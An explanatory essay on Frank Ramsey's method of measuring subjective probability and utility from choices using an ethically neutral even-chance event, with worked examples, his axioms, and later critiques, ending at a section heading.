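# Separating subjective probability from utility with an ethically neutral event

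## Why can a choice not show both what a person believes and what they want?

Decision theory explains a choice under uncertainty by how likely the person thinks each possible result is and how much they value it. An observer sees only the choice. Someone who takes an umbrella may be fairly sure of rain, or may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure both belief and value from choices alone. His method begins with an event that the person thinks is as likely as not and that is "ethically neutral", which means that it makes no difference to how much the person values anything. The term concerns desire rather than morals. Economists took little notice of the method for twenty years. In 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes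 and the psychologist Sidney Siegel, working at Stanford University, tried a version of it on people betting small sums of real money.

### Belief, value and gambles

Subjective probability, or degree of belief, is how likely a person thinks something is, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). After reading the same forecast, one person may believe to degree 0.3 that it will rain, and another to degree 0.6. Donald Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that, on the subjective theory of probability, both may be perfectly reasonable.

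Introspection is a poor way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Ramsey rejected the idea that a degree of belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. Gillies, for example, is quite sure that a slice of bread will nourish and not poison him, but he eats it without any feeling on the matter. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. The evidence for a belief is then what the person does, which also depends on what they want.

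Utility is how much a person values an outcome, which can differ from the outcome's value in money. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the idea to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who observed that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Bernoulli suggested that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that going from £1,000 to £2,000 adds as much utility as going from £1 million to £2 million.

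A gamble is an option that gives one outcome if an event happens and another if it does not. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, give the example of two gambles on a coin. In one, the player wins 5 cents on heads and loses 10 on tails; in the other, the player wins 16 cents on heads and loses 22 on tails. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the subjective probability of getting that outcome. For a player who thinks heads and tails equally likely, and whose utility is simply the number of cents, the 5-cent gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 5 + ½ × (−10) = −2.5 and the 16-cent gamble has one of ½ × 16 + ½ × (−22) = −3. The theory holds that people choose as if to maximize expected utility, so this player takes the 5-cent gamble. A player who had different utilities,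 or who doubted that heads and tails were equally likely, might take the 16-cent gamble instead.

If two options have the same expected utility, the person is indifferent, meaning they prefer neither. Indifference is more useful to an investigator than preference because it gives an equation rather than an inequality, but it is also harder to observe. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who ran an early experiment on utility with Harvard undergraduates and members of the Massachusetts National Guard, counted a subject as indifferent to a bet when the subject accepted it half the time.

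Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius, are measured on an interval scale. The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, but ratios of differences have meaning. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, since 68 is not twice 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* also gives calendar years as an example. Davidson and colleagues apply the idea to utility. Suppose that four outcomes A, B, C and D have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 (5, 7, 9 and 11 would do just as well). Then the gap between A and C is twice the gap between C and D, and the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Each of these statements amounts to a prediction about what the person will choose, and if the predictions fail, it is hard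 to say what the numbers mean.

When a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, knowing they will get what they pick, their choices reveal the order of their preferences but not the size of the gaps between them. For this reason a school of economists, the ordinalists, wanted to give up numerical utility altogether. According to Schwarz, Ramsey observed that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order. A person choosing between coffee for certain and a gamble on tea or milk has to weigh the gap between tea and coffee against the gap between coffee and milk. But they also have to weigh the odds, so their choice depends on both what they want and what they believe.

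### One indifference and two people

Suppose two people, A and B, are each indifferent between £9 for certain and a gamble that pays £36 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it does not. A values money in proportion to its amount and believes in rain to degree ¼, so the gamble has an expected utility of ¼ × 36 = 9, the same as £9 in hand. B values money by its square root and believes in rain to degree ½, so the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √36 = 3, which is also the utility of £9, since √9 = 3. A and B differ both in how likely they think rain is and in how they value money, but an observer could not tell this from their choice.

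With the utility of nothing set at 0, the indifference comes down to one equation:

subjective probability of rain = utility of £9 ÷ utility of £36

The equation has two unknowns, the belief on the left and the ratio of utilities on the right. Someone who knows that utility is proportional to money can infer a belief of 9/36, or ¼, and someone who knows that the person believes in rain to degree ½ can infer that £9 has half the utility of £36. Without either piece of information, any degree of belief between 0 and 1 is possible, given suitable utilities. For example, a person who thought the chance of rain was only 1/16, but for whom utility was proportional to the square of the amount of money, would also be indifferent.

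Repeating the question with bigger prizes does not distinguish A from B, because both always ask for a quarter of the prize. If the prize is £100 if it rains, A asks for £25 in its place. B's expected utility is ½ × 10 = 5, which is the utility of £25, so B also asks for £25.

A different kind of question distinguishes A from B. If each is offered £36 if it stays dry, A, who believes in dry weather to degree ¾, will want £27 to give up the offer, while B will still want £9. This assumes that £36 is worth as much to them in dry weather as in wet. The answer would identify the person to an investigator who already knew that it was either A or B. But if the investigator did not know that, A's two answers would fit equally well a person who believed in rain to degree 0.4 and for whom £9 had 0.4, and £27 had 0.6, of the utility of £36. It therefore matters which choices the investigator asks for,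 and asking for more of them does not by itself solve the problem.

### Betting odds and Ramsey's complaints

The traditional way to measure belief avoids the difficulty by assuming that value is proportional to money. In Schwarz's version, a bet pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and the investigator finds the highest price the person would pay for it. If the price is 80p, the person believes in rain to degree 0.8. In Gillies's more careful procedure, Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient, before the psychologist, Ms A, chooses the stake S. Mr B then pays q times S and receives S if the event occurs. Ms A may make S negative, which makes Mr B the seller of the bet. Since he does not know whether he will be buying or selling, he gains nothing by naming a number that is too low or too high, much as a share dealer has to quote an honest price to a customer who has not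 said whether they want to buy or sell.

This guards against bargaining, but it doesn't separate belief from value. In the rain example, both people are indifferent at £9, so the method assigns each a belief of ¼, which is right for A but wrong by half for B.

Ramsey thought the betting method fundamentally sound but inexact, and compared the difficulty to that of separating two forces that act together. One problem he raised is that each further pound usually adds less utility than the last, as it does for B. Small stakes are the natural remedy, but how well they work depends on the person. Take someone who believes in rain to degree ½, has £10,000 in the bank, and values total wealth by its square root. This person would want £17.99 in place of a chance of £36, so the bet gives a belief of 0.4998, and the error is negligible. But B values winnings as if starting from nothing, and would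 ask for 9p in place of a chance of 36p. Ramsey also objected that very small stakes introduce a new source of error, because people cannot be bothered with trifles. Gillies replies that an experimenter can find stakes too small to hurt Mr B but large enough to make him think, especially if he is willing to cooperate. Gillies prefers this to measuring utility, which he regards as virtually impossible, and points out that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who arrived at the subjective theory independently of Ramsey, had students name betting quotients on football matches. The reply is fair if the stakes are small change to the bettor and the bettor thinks of them that way, but the experimenter has to take the second condition on trust.

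Another complaint was that people may like or dislike betting itself. A person who enjoys the excitement might pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 on heads, while believing in heads only to degree ½. This worry predates Ramsey. According to Zappia's *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (2026), the economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall both accepted that the utility of extra money diminishes, but refused to apply expected utility to risky choices because they saw no way to separate the pleasure of gambling from the utility of the prizes.

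Offering a bet can also change the opinion it is meant to measure, because a stranger who is eager to bet against a horse may know something about it. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field with a charge that disturbs the field. Schwarz gives an extreme case in which a man is nearly sure that he will buy no bets today. He should still not pay close to £1 for a bet that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying it guarantees that he loses. Even perfect knowledge of his utilities would not let us infer his original opinion from the price he would pay.

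### Taking the probabilities as known

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on the theory of games, instead took probabilities as known long-run frequencies and used them to measure utility. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of £36 is 1, the utility of £9 is the chance of £36 that the person finds exactly as good as £9 for certain. If rain falls on a quarter of such days, indifference between £9 for certain and the bet on rain gives £9 a quarter of the utility of £36 for both A and B. This gets B's utilities wrong, whereas the betting method got B's belief wrong. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that one could treat probability and utility together from the start, but they did not pursue the idea.

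Mosteller and Nogee assumed in their experiment that subjects knew the probabilities. A subject could refuse a bet, or accept it and either lose 5 cents or win some larger sum, depending on a chance event of stated probability. The experimenters varied the sum until the subject was indifferent. Suppose the stated chance of losing is ½ and a subject becomes indifferent when the prize reaches 7 cents. If the subject believes the stated chance, winning 7 cents must be exactly as good as losing 5 cents is bad. If utility is instead proportional to money, the same choice means that the subject puts the chance of losing at 7/12 rather than ½. Mosteller and Nogee pointed out that their data could also be read this second way.

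Anyone who made both assumptions would have to predict that people always take the option with the higher average payoff in money. The subjects had a card showing, in effect, which option that was, and Davidson and colleagues report that none of the fourteen consistently chose it. So for each subject, either at least one of the assumptions was false or something else, such as a taste for gambling, affected the choices. The stakes were only cents, so the result also counts against the hope that keeping sums small is enough to make people value money in proportion to its amount.

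A decision depends on how likely the person believes an outcome is, whatever its true frequency, and on how much they want it, whatever its price. Davidson and colleagues saw no more reason to assume that believed probabilities match true frequencies than to assume that desire matches price. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) rejected the first assumption more firmly. They wrote that identifying subjective with objective probability was "almost certainly not justified empirically", and that a theory would have to deal with probability and utility at the same time.

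Ramsey tried to separate what a person believes from what they want without assuming either the probabilities or the shape of the utility curve, as Zappia stresses. Bernoulli had assumed the shape of the curve, and von Neumann and Morgenstern would later assume the probabilities. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" as sketching a proposal for measuring credences, or subjective probabilities, empirically. An investigator who may not assume in advance what a person believes or how much the person values anything still needs to find a choice that can supply the first number.

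## How did Ramsey measure value and belief from choices?

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) began with an event that a person considers as likely as not. Suppose someone wants one prize more than another, but does not mind which prize comes with heads and which with tails. That person must think heads as likely as tails, and an investigator can find this out without knowing how much either prize is worth to them. Ramsey used an event of this kind to measure utility, and then used the utilities to measure how strongly the person believes everything else.

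### Keynes's relations and the readiness to act

Ramsey's essay begins by disputing the theory of probability in the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes had argued that one fixed logical relation holds between any piece of evidence and any conclusion, and that this relation determines how strongly a rational person who is certain of the evidence should believe the conclusion. He thought that people could perceive these relations, at least in some cases.

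Ramsey answered that he did not perceive logical relations of probability between propositions. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about which relation holds in a given case. They all agree that a coin has a probability of ½ of landing heads, but cannot say exactly what evidence the ½ is relative to. A logical relation should be easy to see between propositions as simple as "This is red" and "That is blue", yet no one claims to know the probability. He compared this to a world in which everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether an object was round or square. When he tried to judge how probable one proposition made another, he found himself imagining that he knew only the first and guessing how confident he would then be of the second.

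On this view, a theory of probability has to begin with confidence and a way to measure it. Ramsey measured it by a person's readiness to act. Bertrand Russell had objected to an earlier view of this kind, arguing that many of the beliefs we have in a train of thought never lead us to do anything. Ramsey replied that a belief is something that would lead to action in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. He rarely thought about his belief that the earth is round, but he would act on it whenever it was relevant.

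Ramsey also didn't think that an investigator has to know what lies behind the readiness to act. Physicists had measured electric current by how far it deflected a magnetic needle while they could still only guess what a current was. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, finds this too easy, because James Clerk Maxwell, who said much the same about electricity, regarded an account that stopped at the effects as incomplete. That is a fair objection to Ramsey's psychology, which explains little about how beliefs form or how to tell a belief from an idle fancy. It is a weaker objection to his method of measurement, because the needle gave useful readings long before anyone had the complete theory.

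The harder problem was to give the numbers a meaning. We can easily stipulate that 1 stands for full belief, 0 for full disbelief, and ½ for believing a proposition and its negation equally, but it is much less clear what a belief of ⅔ is. On Mohs' scale of hardness, diamond scores 10 and the next hardest mineral 9 only because Mohs chose those numbers. Adding lengths, however, has a physical meaning, because two rods can be laid end to end. Beliefs cannot be combined this way, so Ramsey needed another way to give meaning to adding degrees of belief.

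### A traveller at a crossroads

In his first attempt, Ramsey assumes that utilities are known. A traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and takes it, while looking out for someone to ask. A man who knows the way is half a mile off across the fields. Whether it is worth walking over to ask him depends on how tiresome the walk is, how bad it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how confident the traveller is that the road is right. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour they will accept.

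Let *r* be the utility of arriving at the right place, *w* that of arriving at the wrong one, and *f(d)* the cost of a detour of *d* yards. A traveller who believes to degree *b* that the road is right expects *br* + (1 − *b*)*w* from pressing on, and *r* − *f(d)* from asking. At the longest detour the traveller would just be willing to make, the two are equal, which gives:

*b* = 1 − *f(d)* ÷ (*r* − *w*)

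If the right place is worth 100, the wrong place is worth 0, and the traveller would accept a detour with a disutility of at most 20, then *b* is 0.8.

The example assumes that people maximize expected utility, which Ramsey called the mathematical expectation. He proposed this as a law of psychology and kept it throughout, but he then dropped the assumption that the utilities are known and tried to infer them from choices as well.

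### Finding an even chance

For this purpose Ramsey imagined an investigator with "the power of the Almighty", who can offer a person any possible course of events. By offering one such "world" against another, the investigator can learn the order in which the person ranks them. As with tea, coffee and milk, the order shows nothing about the size of the gaps. To get at those, the investigator also offers worlds with conditions attached. Would the person rather have α for certain, or β if some proposition *p* is true and γ if it is false? (Here *p* might say that a certain event happens, and each Greek letter stands for a world and also for its utility.)

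A person who cares about *p* itself may not choose on the basis of the prizes alone. If the prizes depend on whether their own team wins, for example, they may choose partly out of loyalty. This is why Ramsey began with an ethically neutral proposition. Philosophers dispute whether any proposition is perfectly neutral, but a coin toss in which nobody has any other stake will do for now.

Suppose the person prefers α to β. The investigator offers two gambles:

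- α if the coin lands heads, β if it lands tails
- β if the coin lands heads, α if it lands tails

If the person is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. With *b* for the person's degree of belief in heads, this means that:

*b*α + (1 − *b*)β = *b*β + (1 − *b*)α

Moving everything to one side gives (2*b* − 1)(α − β) = 0. Since the person prefers α to β, α − β is not zero, so 2*b* − 1 must be zero and *b* = ½.

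The investigator doesn't need to know how large α − β is, only that the person prefers one prize to the other. The prizes could be a holiday and an afternoon at the dentist's. If the person valued both prizes equally, they would be indifferent to swapping them whatever they thought of the coin, and the investigator would learn nothing about their belief. If the person prefers to have the better prize on heads, they think heads is more likely than tails, and the investigator has to look for another coin.

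Ramsey added the axiom that if a proposition passes this test with one pair of prizes, it passes with every pair. Without it, a person might believe in heads to degree ½ when playing for holidays and to some other degree when playing for money. He also noted that the prizes must leave *p* open, since a world in which the coin has landed heads cannot be the prize for tails. Elliott infers that these "worlds" are descriptions that settle everything except *p*, rather than complete courses of events.

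### From an even chance to a scale of value

With an even-chance event in hand, Ramsey could say what it means for two gaps in value to be equal. He defined the difference between α and β as equal to the difference between γ and δ when the person is indifferent between these gambles:

- α if heads, δ if tails
- β if heads, γ if tails

The definition looks odd until one works it through. Because the person gives heads and tails the same weight, the indifference means that:

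½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ

The halves cancel, leaving α + δ = β + γ, or α − β = γ − δ. As Elliott explains, a person's preference between two gambles normally depends on both their beliefs and their utilities, but here belief has the same effect on every term and drops out, leaving a fact about utility alone.

B, from the rain example, values money by its square root. B would be indifferent between a gamble that pays £36 on heads and nothing on tails, and one that pays £16 on heads and £4 on tails, since 6 + 0 = 4 + 2. So for B, going from £16 to £36 adds as much value as going from nothing to £4. A, who values money in proportion to its amount, would much prefer the first gamble, because 36 + 0 is more than 16 + 4.

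*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) shows how to turn these comparisons into a scale. The investigator picks any two outcomes that the person does not value equally and assigns 1 to the better and 0 to the worse. An outcome that the person finds exactly as good as a toss-up between the two lies halfway, at 0.5. The outcome halfway between that one and the worse original outcome lies at 0.25 (Bradley's text mistakenly gives 0.75), and the investigator can keep halving the gaps until the scale is as fine as they like. The scale also extends beyond 0 and 1. An outcome gets 2 if the better original outcome lies halfway between it and the worse one, and −1 if the worse original outcome lies halfway between it and the better one.

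The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for any interval scale.

### Belief in everything else

The scale makes it possible to measure belief in propositions that are not even chances. Suppose the person is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that gives β if *p* is true and γ if it is false. If *b* is the person's degree of belief in *p*, then α = *b*β + (1 − *b*)γ, and therefore:

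*b* = (α − γ) ÷ (β − γ)

The degree of belief in *p* is the difference in value between the sure outcome and the worse prize, divided by the difference in value between the two prizes. Ramsey described this as roughly the odds at which the person would bet on *p*, with the stakes in differences of value instead of the money used in the older betting method.

This resolves the rain example. A and B were both indifferent between £9 for certain and £36 if it rained. An investigator who now offers each of them coin tosses will get different answers. A finds a toss-up between £36 and nothing exactly as good as £18, while B finds it exactly as good as £9. The full results are these:

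| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between nothing and £36 (0.5 on the scale) | £18 | £9 |
| Halfway between nothing and that sum (0.25) | £9 | £2.25 |
| Halfway between that sum and £36 (0.75) | £27 | £20.25 |
| Sum for which £36 is the halfway point (2) | £72 | £144 |
| Position of £9 on the scale | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Degree of belief in rain | ¼ | ½ |

For A, £9 lies a quarter of the way in value from nothing to £36, so A believes in rain to degree ¼. For B it lies halfway, so B believes in rain to degree ½. The method also gives the correct degree of belief for the person who thought the chance of rain was only 1/16 and whose utility was proportional to the square of the amount of money. Repeatedly halving that person's scale gives about £25.46, £18, about £12.73 and £9, so £9 lies 1/16 of the way up.

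One coin toss is not always enough to distinguish two people's utilities. The earlier example included a person who gave the same two answers as A about the weather, but believed in rain to degree 0.4 and valued £9 at 0.4 and £27 at 0.6 of the utility of £36. That person might well agree with A that £18 is halfway in utility between nothing and £36. But A is indifferent between £9 for certain and a toss-up between £18 and nothing, while the other person would take the £9, because it is worth 0.4 to them and the toss-up only 0.25. The investigator therefore has to keep asking such questions until the scale includes the outcome that appears in the bet.

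At this last stage the proposition need not be ethically neutral. Ramsey required only that the prize β include *p* being true and the prize γ include *p* being false. For someone who hates rain, the prize is "£36 on a wet day", and the investigator uses the coin to measure the value of the money and the weather together. The rain example is simpler because it assumes that a given sum is worth as much to A and B in wet weather as in dry.

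The order of the steps keeps the method from being circular. The swapping test requires no measured belief or utility, the scale of value requires only the even chance, and the measure of belief requires only the scale.

### What the axioms do

People whose choices were erratic enough would give answers that fitted no scale at all. Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. In words, they are roughly as follows:

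1. There is at least one even-chance proposition.
2. Any even-chance proposition can replace any other. If two gambles on a coin are equally good, the same gambles on whether a die shows an odd number are equally good too.
3. If one option is exactly as good as another, and that one is exactly as good as a third, then so are the first and the third.
4. The same holds for differences in value. Two differences that are each equal to some other difference are equal to one another.
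5. Given any three outcomes, there is a fourth that makes the difference between it and one of them equal to the difference between the other two.
6. Between any two outcomes there is one exactly halfway.
7. The series of values has no gaps, so that an endless progression of values has a limit.
8. No difference in value is infinitely larger than another. Enough equal steps, however small, will eventually cover any distance.

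Ramsey named the last of these the "axiom of Archimedes" but did not state it, so the explanation here follows the usual meaning of the term.

The requirement about equal differences limits which preferences a person can consistently hold. Suppose that a person finds £9 exactly as good as a toss-up between nothing and £36, and £36 exactly as good as a toss-up between £9 and £81. Then the steps in value from nothing to £9, from £9 to £36, and from £36 to £81 are all equal. The person must therefore also be indifferent between a toss-up for £9 or £36 and a toss-up for nothing or £81. B, who values the four prizes at 0, 3, 6 and 9, is indifferent because 3 + 6 = 0 + 9. A person who preferred the toss-up for £9 or £36 would break the axiom, and £9, £36 and £81 would have no consistent places on the scale.

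Other axioms concern which outcomes are available more than how the person chooses. B's halfway point between nothing and £2.25 is 56¼p, which nobody can pay in coins, and further halving produces even smaller fractions of a penny. Experimenters also have a limited number of prizes, and their subjects have limited patience, so Davidson and Suppes later wrote axioms for a finite set of outcomes.

A representation theorem is a proof that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, then numbers of a certain kind describe them. Ramsey's theorem says that if a person's preferences satisfy the eight axioms, their outcomes can be given utilities whose differences are equal exactly when his coin-toss definition makes them equal. Bradley argues that the proof depends on a theory of measurement that goes back to the German mathematician Otto Hölder. The theory concerns any set of things for which one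 can say when the gap between two of them is at least as large as the gap between two others. Numbers can represent the gaps if five conditions hold:

- Any two gaps can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Reversing the direction of two gaps reverses their order.
- Joining larger gaps end to end gives a larger total than joining smaller ones.
- Within any gap, one can mark off a smaller gap from either end.
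- No gap is infinitely larger than another.

The numbers are then fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. In effect, the investigator picks a small step in value and counts how many such steps separate one outcome from another. This gives Ramsey the substitute he was looking for to laying rods end to end. On Bradley's reconstruction, Ramsey's coin-toss definition provides a way to compare gaps in value, his axioms ensure that the comparison meets the five conditions, and Hölder's theory then yields the numerical measure. The mathematics doesn't depend on whether Ramsey knew Hölder's work. Bradley thinks he would have, but Suppes doubts it because the only writer on measurement whom Ramsey cites is the much less sophisticated Norman Campbell.

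All eight of Ramsey's axioms concern value rather than comparisons of belief. Suppes contrasts this with de Finetti, who hoped to start from judgments that one event is at least as probable as another and leave utility out. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg later found a set of such judgments that satisfied all of de Finetti's axioms but that no assignment of probabilities could match. The survey *Measurement of Subjective Probability* also distinguishes approaches that relate beliefs to one another from those, like Ramsey's, that relate beliefs and desires to choice. Because Ramsey measured value first, he could define belief without a separate set of axioms for it.

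Ramsey also required that the fraction defining a person's belief in *p* be the same whatever prizes the investigator uses. B meets this condition, because B would ask for £25 in place of a bet that pays £100 if it rains, and √25 is half of √100, just as √9 is half of √36. If B asked for £36 instead of £25, the larger bet would give a belief of 0.6 and the smaller one a belief of 0.5. Ramsey accepted that in such a case there is no degree of belief to measure.

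### From conditional bets to the laws of probability

Ramsey wanted both to measure degrees of belief and to show that they obey the laws of probability. For the second aim, he introduced the degree of belief in one proposition given another, which corresponds to a bet that is called off if the second proposition is false. He said such bets were common in the eighteenth century.

Suppose two options give a person the same outcome if it stays dry, so only the outcomes in rain affect the comparison. If it rains, the first option gives an outcome worth 20, and the second gives one worth 100 if there is thunder and 0 if there is none. A person who is indifferent between the options believes in thunder given rain to degree 20/100, or 0.2. In general, if the first option's outcome in rain is worth α, and the second's is worth γ with thunder and δ without, the degree of belief in thunder given rain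 is (α − δ) ÷ (γ − δ).

A conditional degree of belief describes what the person believes now. Ramsey warned that it may differ from what they would believe if they learned that the condition was true, because learning this might change their other opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) gives the example of someone about to draw a card and look at it, from a pile containing two red kings and one black one. Their degree of belief that the card will be red, given that it is a king, is ⅔. But if they do draw a king, they will see its colour, so they will not believe to degree ⅔ that it is red.

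The product law says that the degree of belief in two things together equals the degree of belief in one multiplied by the degree of belief in the other given the first. Ramsey proved it by building one bet out of two. Suppose a person believes in rain to degree ½, and in thunder given rain to degree 0.2. They are then indifferent between no change and a bet that gains 5 units of utility if it rains and loses 5 if it does not. On a rainy day, they would also be willing to exchange the gain of 5 for a bet on thunder that gives 45 if there is thunder and loses 5 if there is none, since 0.2 × 45 − 0.8 × 5 = 5. Putting the two together makes a single bet that gains 45 if there is both rain and thunder and loses 5 otherwise. The person is indifferent between this bet and no change, so their belief in rain and thunder together is:

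(0 − (−5)) ÷ (45 − (−5)) = 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1

This is ½ × 0.2, as the law requires. The general proof does the same with letters. Let *b* be the belief in rain and *c* the belief in thunder given rain, with *c* above zero. For any stake *t*, the person is indifferent between no change and a bet that gains (1 − *b*)*t* if it rains and loses *bt* if it does not. Ramsey then adds a bet on thunder given rain, with a stake of *t*/*c*, chosen so that the person loses the same amount in rain without thunder as in dry weather. The combined bet gains *t*/*c* − *bt* if it rains and thunders, and loses *bt* otherwise. The belief in both is therefore *bt* ÷ (*t*/*c*), which is *bc*.

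The proof of the addition law is short. A rainy day either has thunder or does not, and the beliefs in thunder and in no thunder, given rain, add up to 1. Multiplying each by the belief in rain gives the beliefs in rain with thunder and in rain without it, so these two add up to the belief in rain. The same reasoning gives the more familiar rule that if two propositions cannot both be true, the belief that one or the other is true is the sum of the beliefs in each.

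Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, an extension of logic to beliefs that fall short of certainty. They rule out certain combinations of beliefs but do not determine how strongly a person should believe in rain, which Keynes's relations were supposed to do. He added that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke these laws. For example, someone who believed to degree 0.6 that it would rain, and also to degree 0.6 that it would stay dry, would pay 60 units for a bet that returns 100 if it rains and another 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it stays dry. They would spend 120 and get back 100 either way.

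### What Ramsey left unproved

Ramsey gave no full proof of his representation theorem. He said that working out the mathematical logic would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result that was only good to two. Suppes still considers the axioms essentially correct, and Bradley's reconstruction supports that judgment for the part that concerns utility. Ramsey also didn't prove his claim that a cunning bettor can exploit a person whose beliefs break the laws of probability, or the converse, that nobody can exploit a person whose beliefs obey them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti published a detailed proof of both in 1931 without knowing of Ramsey's work, though writers now usually credit the converse to John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman, who proved it in 1955.

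Ramsey's account of belief has a more awkward gap. He assumed, without saying why he needed to, that for any proposition and any level of value, there is a world at that level in which the proposition is true and another in which it is false. Bradley found that the proof of the addition law depends on this assumption, and that the assumption is inconsistent with the way Ramsey had set up his worlds. Bradley's replacement is consistent, though it assumes a lot about what people can imagine. He drops complete worlds and assumes instead that any possibility, however good or bad on the whole, could come with circumstances that made it as good or bad as any other. For example, a flood could come with enough good fortune to be as welcome as a fine day.

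The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Ramsey point out that his definition of belief presupposes one of the laws he derived from it, that the beliefs in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. His formula for a gamble assumes this by giving one prize the weight *b* and the other the weight 1 − *b*. The derivation also shows only that the laws hold for people who maximize expected utility, and Bradley observes that Ramsey offered little argument that people do or should. Someone who doubted expected utility would have no reason to accept the axiom about equal differences either, since its main merit is that it gives those differences a meaning. This weakens the case for the laws of probability as a logic that everyone must obey. As Bradley says, it hardly affects the method of measurement, because a measuring procedure may rely on a theory of the thing it measures. A mercury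 thermometer, for example, relies on a theory of how mercury expands.

### What he assumed about how people act

Ramsey's theory assumes that people do what they think most likely to bring about what they want. He described this view as "now universally discarded" by psychologists, but thought it a useful approximation, especially for people's self-conscious or professional lives, just as Newtonian mechanics remained useful after Einstein. The theory doesn't assume that people are selfish or seek only pleasure, since they may want other people's happiness or anything else. Elliott reads the assumption narrowly, as applying to the preferences people form when they think a choice over carefully, while sober and not in distress, and he finds it quite plausible there.

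Ramsey's method still relies heavily on expected utility theory being approximately true of people, because it constructs the scale of value entirely from even chances and then uses that scale to measure beliefs of every other degree. Ramsey noticed this and wrote that a scale defined by expected utility at ½ could be expected to suit other degrees of belief too, but this is an assumption about psychology. A person might treat even chances as the theory says and still give too much weight to a chance of one in a hundred. The scale would then be sound, but the measurement of that person's belief would be wrong.

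Ramsey had complained that proposing a bet can change the opinion it is meant to measure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that Ramsey's imaginary offers have the same problem. A person who came to believe that an experimenter could make tomorrow sunny if a coin landed heads, and snowy if it landed tails, would also have changed their mind about many other things. Bradley replies that the person need not believe in any such power. The investigator can ask which of two possibilities they would prefer to be true, and build the scale from the answers. This brings back some introspection, which Ramsey distrusted, but people only have to report what they would prefer, not find a number such as 0.7 by introspection. However, the method no longer works on creatures that cannot answer questions, whereas one that relied only on observed choices would apply, in Bradley's phrase, "just as [well]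 to earthworms as to philosophers".

In a 1929 note quoted by Zappia, Ramsey wrote that his paper was wrong to treat partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure, and that a developed science would not accept psychology of that sort. Russell took this as a retraction. The Cambridge repository's summary of Ramsey's manuscript *Probability and Partial Belief* describes a smaller change, in which subjective probability becomes a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility. The algebra is the same on either reading, but on the second, choices that fit no scale show that the person is inconsistent, not just that the psychologist failed to measure a belief.

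## What makes a proposition ethically neutral, and are there any?

Ramsey's test for an even chance works only if the person does not care about the event itself. He explained this condition in two sentences and assumed that some propositions meet it. Later philosophers have disagreed about how to define such propositions and whether any exist.

### A puppy, a kitten and a disease

Elliott illustrates the problem with a gamble in which a person wins either a puppy or a kitten, depending on whether puppies spread disease and kittens do not. A person who cares about their health will value the puppy less if puppies spread disease, so the event that decides the prize also changes what the prize is worth to them.

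Some numbers show how this misleads an investigator. Suppose the kitten is worth 0 to someone in either case, while the puppy is worth 9 if puppies are harmless and 3 if they spread disease. The person believes to degree ¾ that they spread disease. Ramsey's test offers two gambles:

- the puppy if puppies spread disease, the kitten if they do not
- the kitten if puppies spread disease, the puppy if they do not

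The expected utility is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2.25 for the first and ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 9 = 2.25 for the second. The person is therefore indifferent between them, and prefers the puppy to the kitten whatever the facts about disease. The investigator would conclude that the person believes in the disease to degree ½, when the actual degree is ¾.

The error would carry over into everything measured afterwards. Suppose the same person values money in proportion to its amount, and values it equally whether or not puppies spread disease. They would find £36 if puppies spread disease, and nothing otherwise, as good as £27 for certain. An investigator who took their degree of belief in the disease to be ½ would place £27 halfway in value between nothing and £36. Further halving would place £20.25 at ¼ of the way up the scale, about £15.19 at 1/8, about £11.39 at 1/16 and about £8.54 at 1/32, so £9 would lie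 below 1/16. If this person were also indifferent between £9 for certain and £36 if it rained, the investigator would put their degree of belief in rain below 1/16, when it is actually ¼.

An investigator who repeated the swap with money would notice something wrong, because the person would much rather receive the £36 if puppies spread disease than if they do not. But the two tests would then disagree, and the investigator would need a reason to trust one of them. Ramsey's reason was neutrality. When a gamble depends on a proposition *p* that the person believes to degree *b*, its utility is really:

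*b* × utility of the first prize with *p* true + (1 − *b*) × utility of the second prize with *p* false

If *p* is neutral, each prize has the same utility whether *p* is true, false, or left open. The formula then reduces to the simpler one in Ramsey's algebra.

### Worlds that differ in one fact

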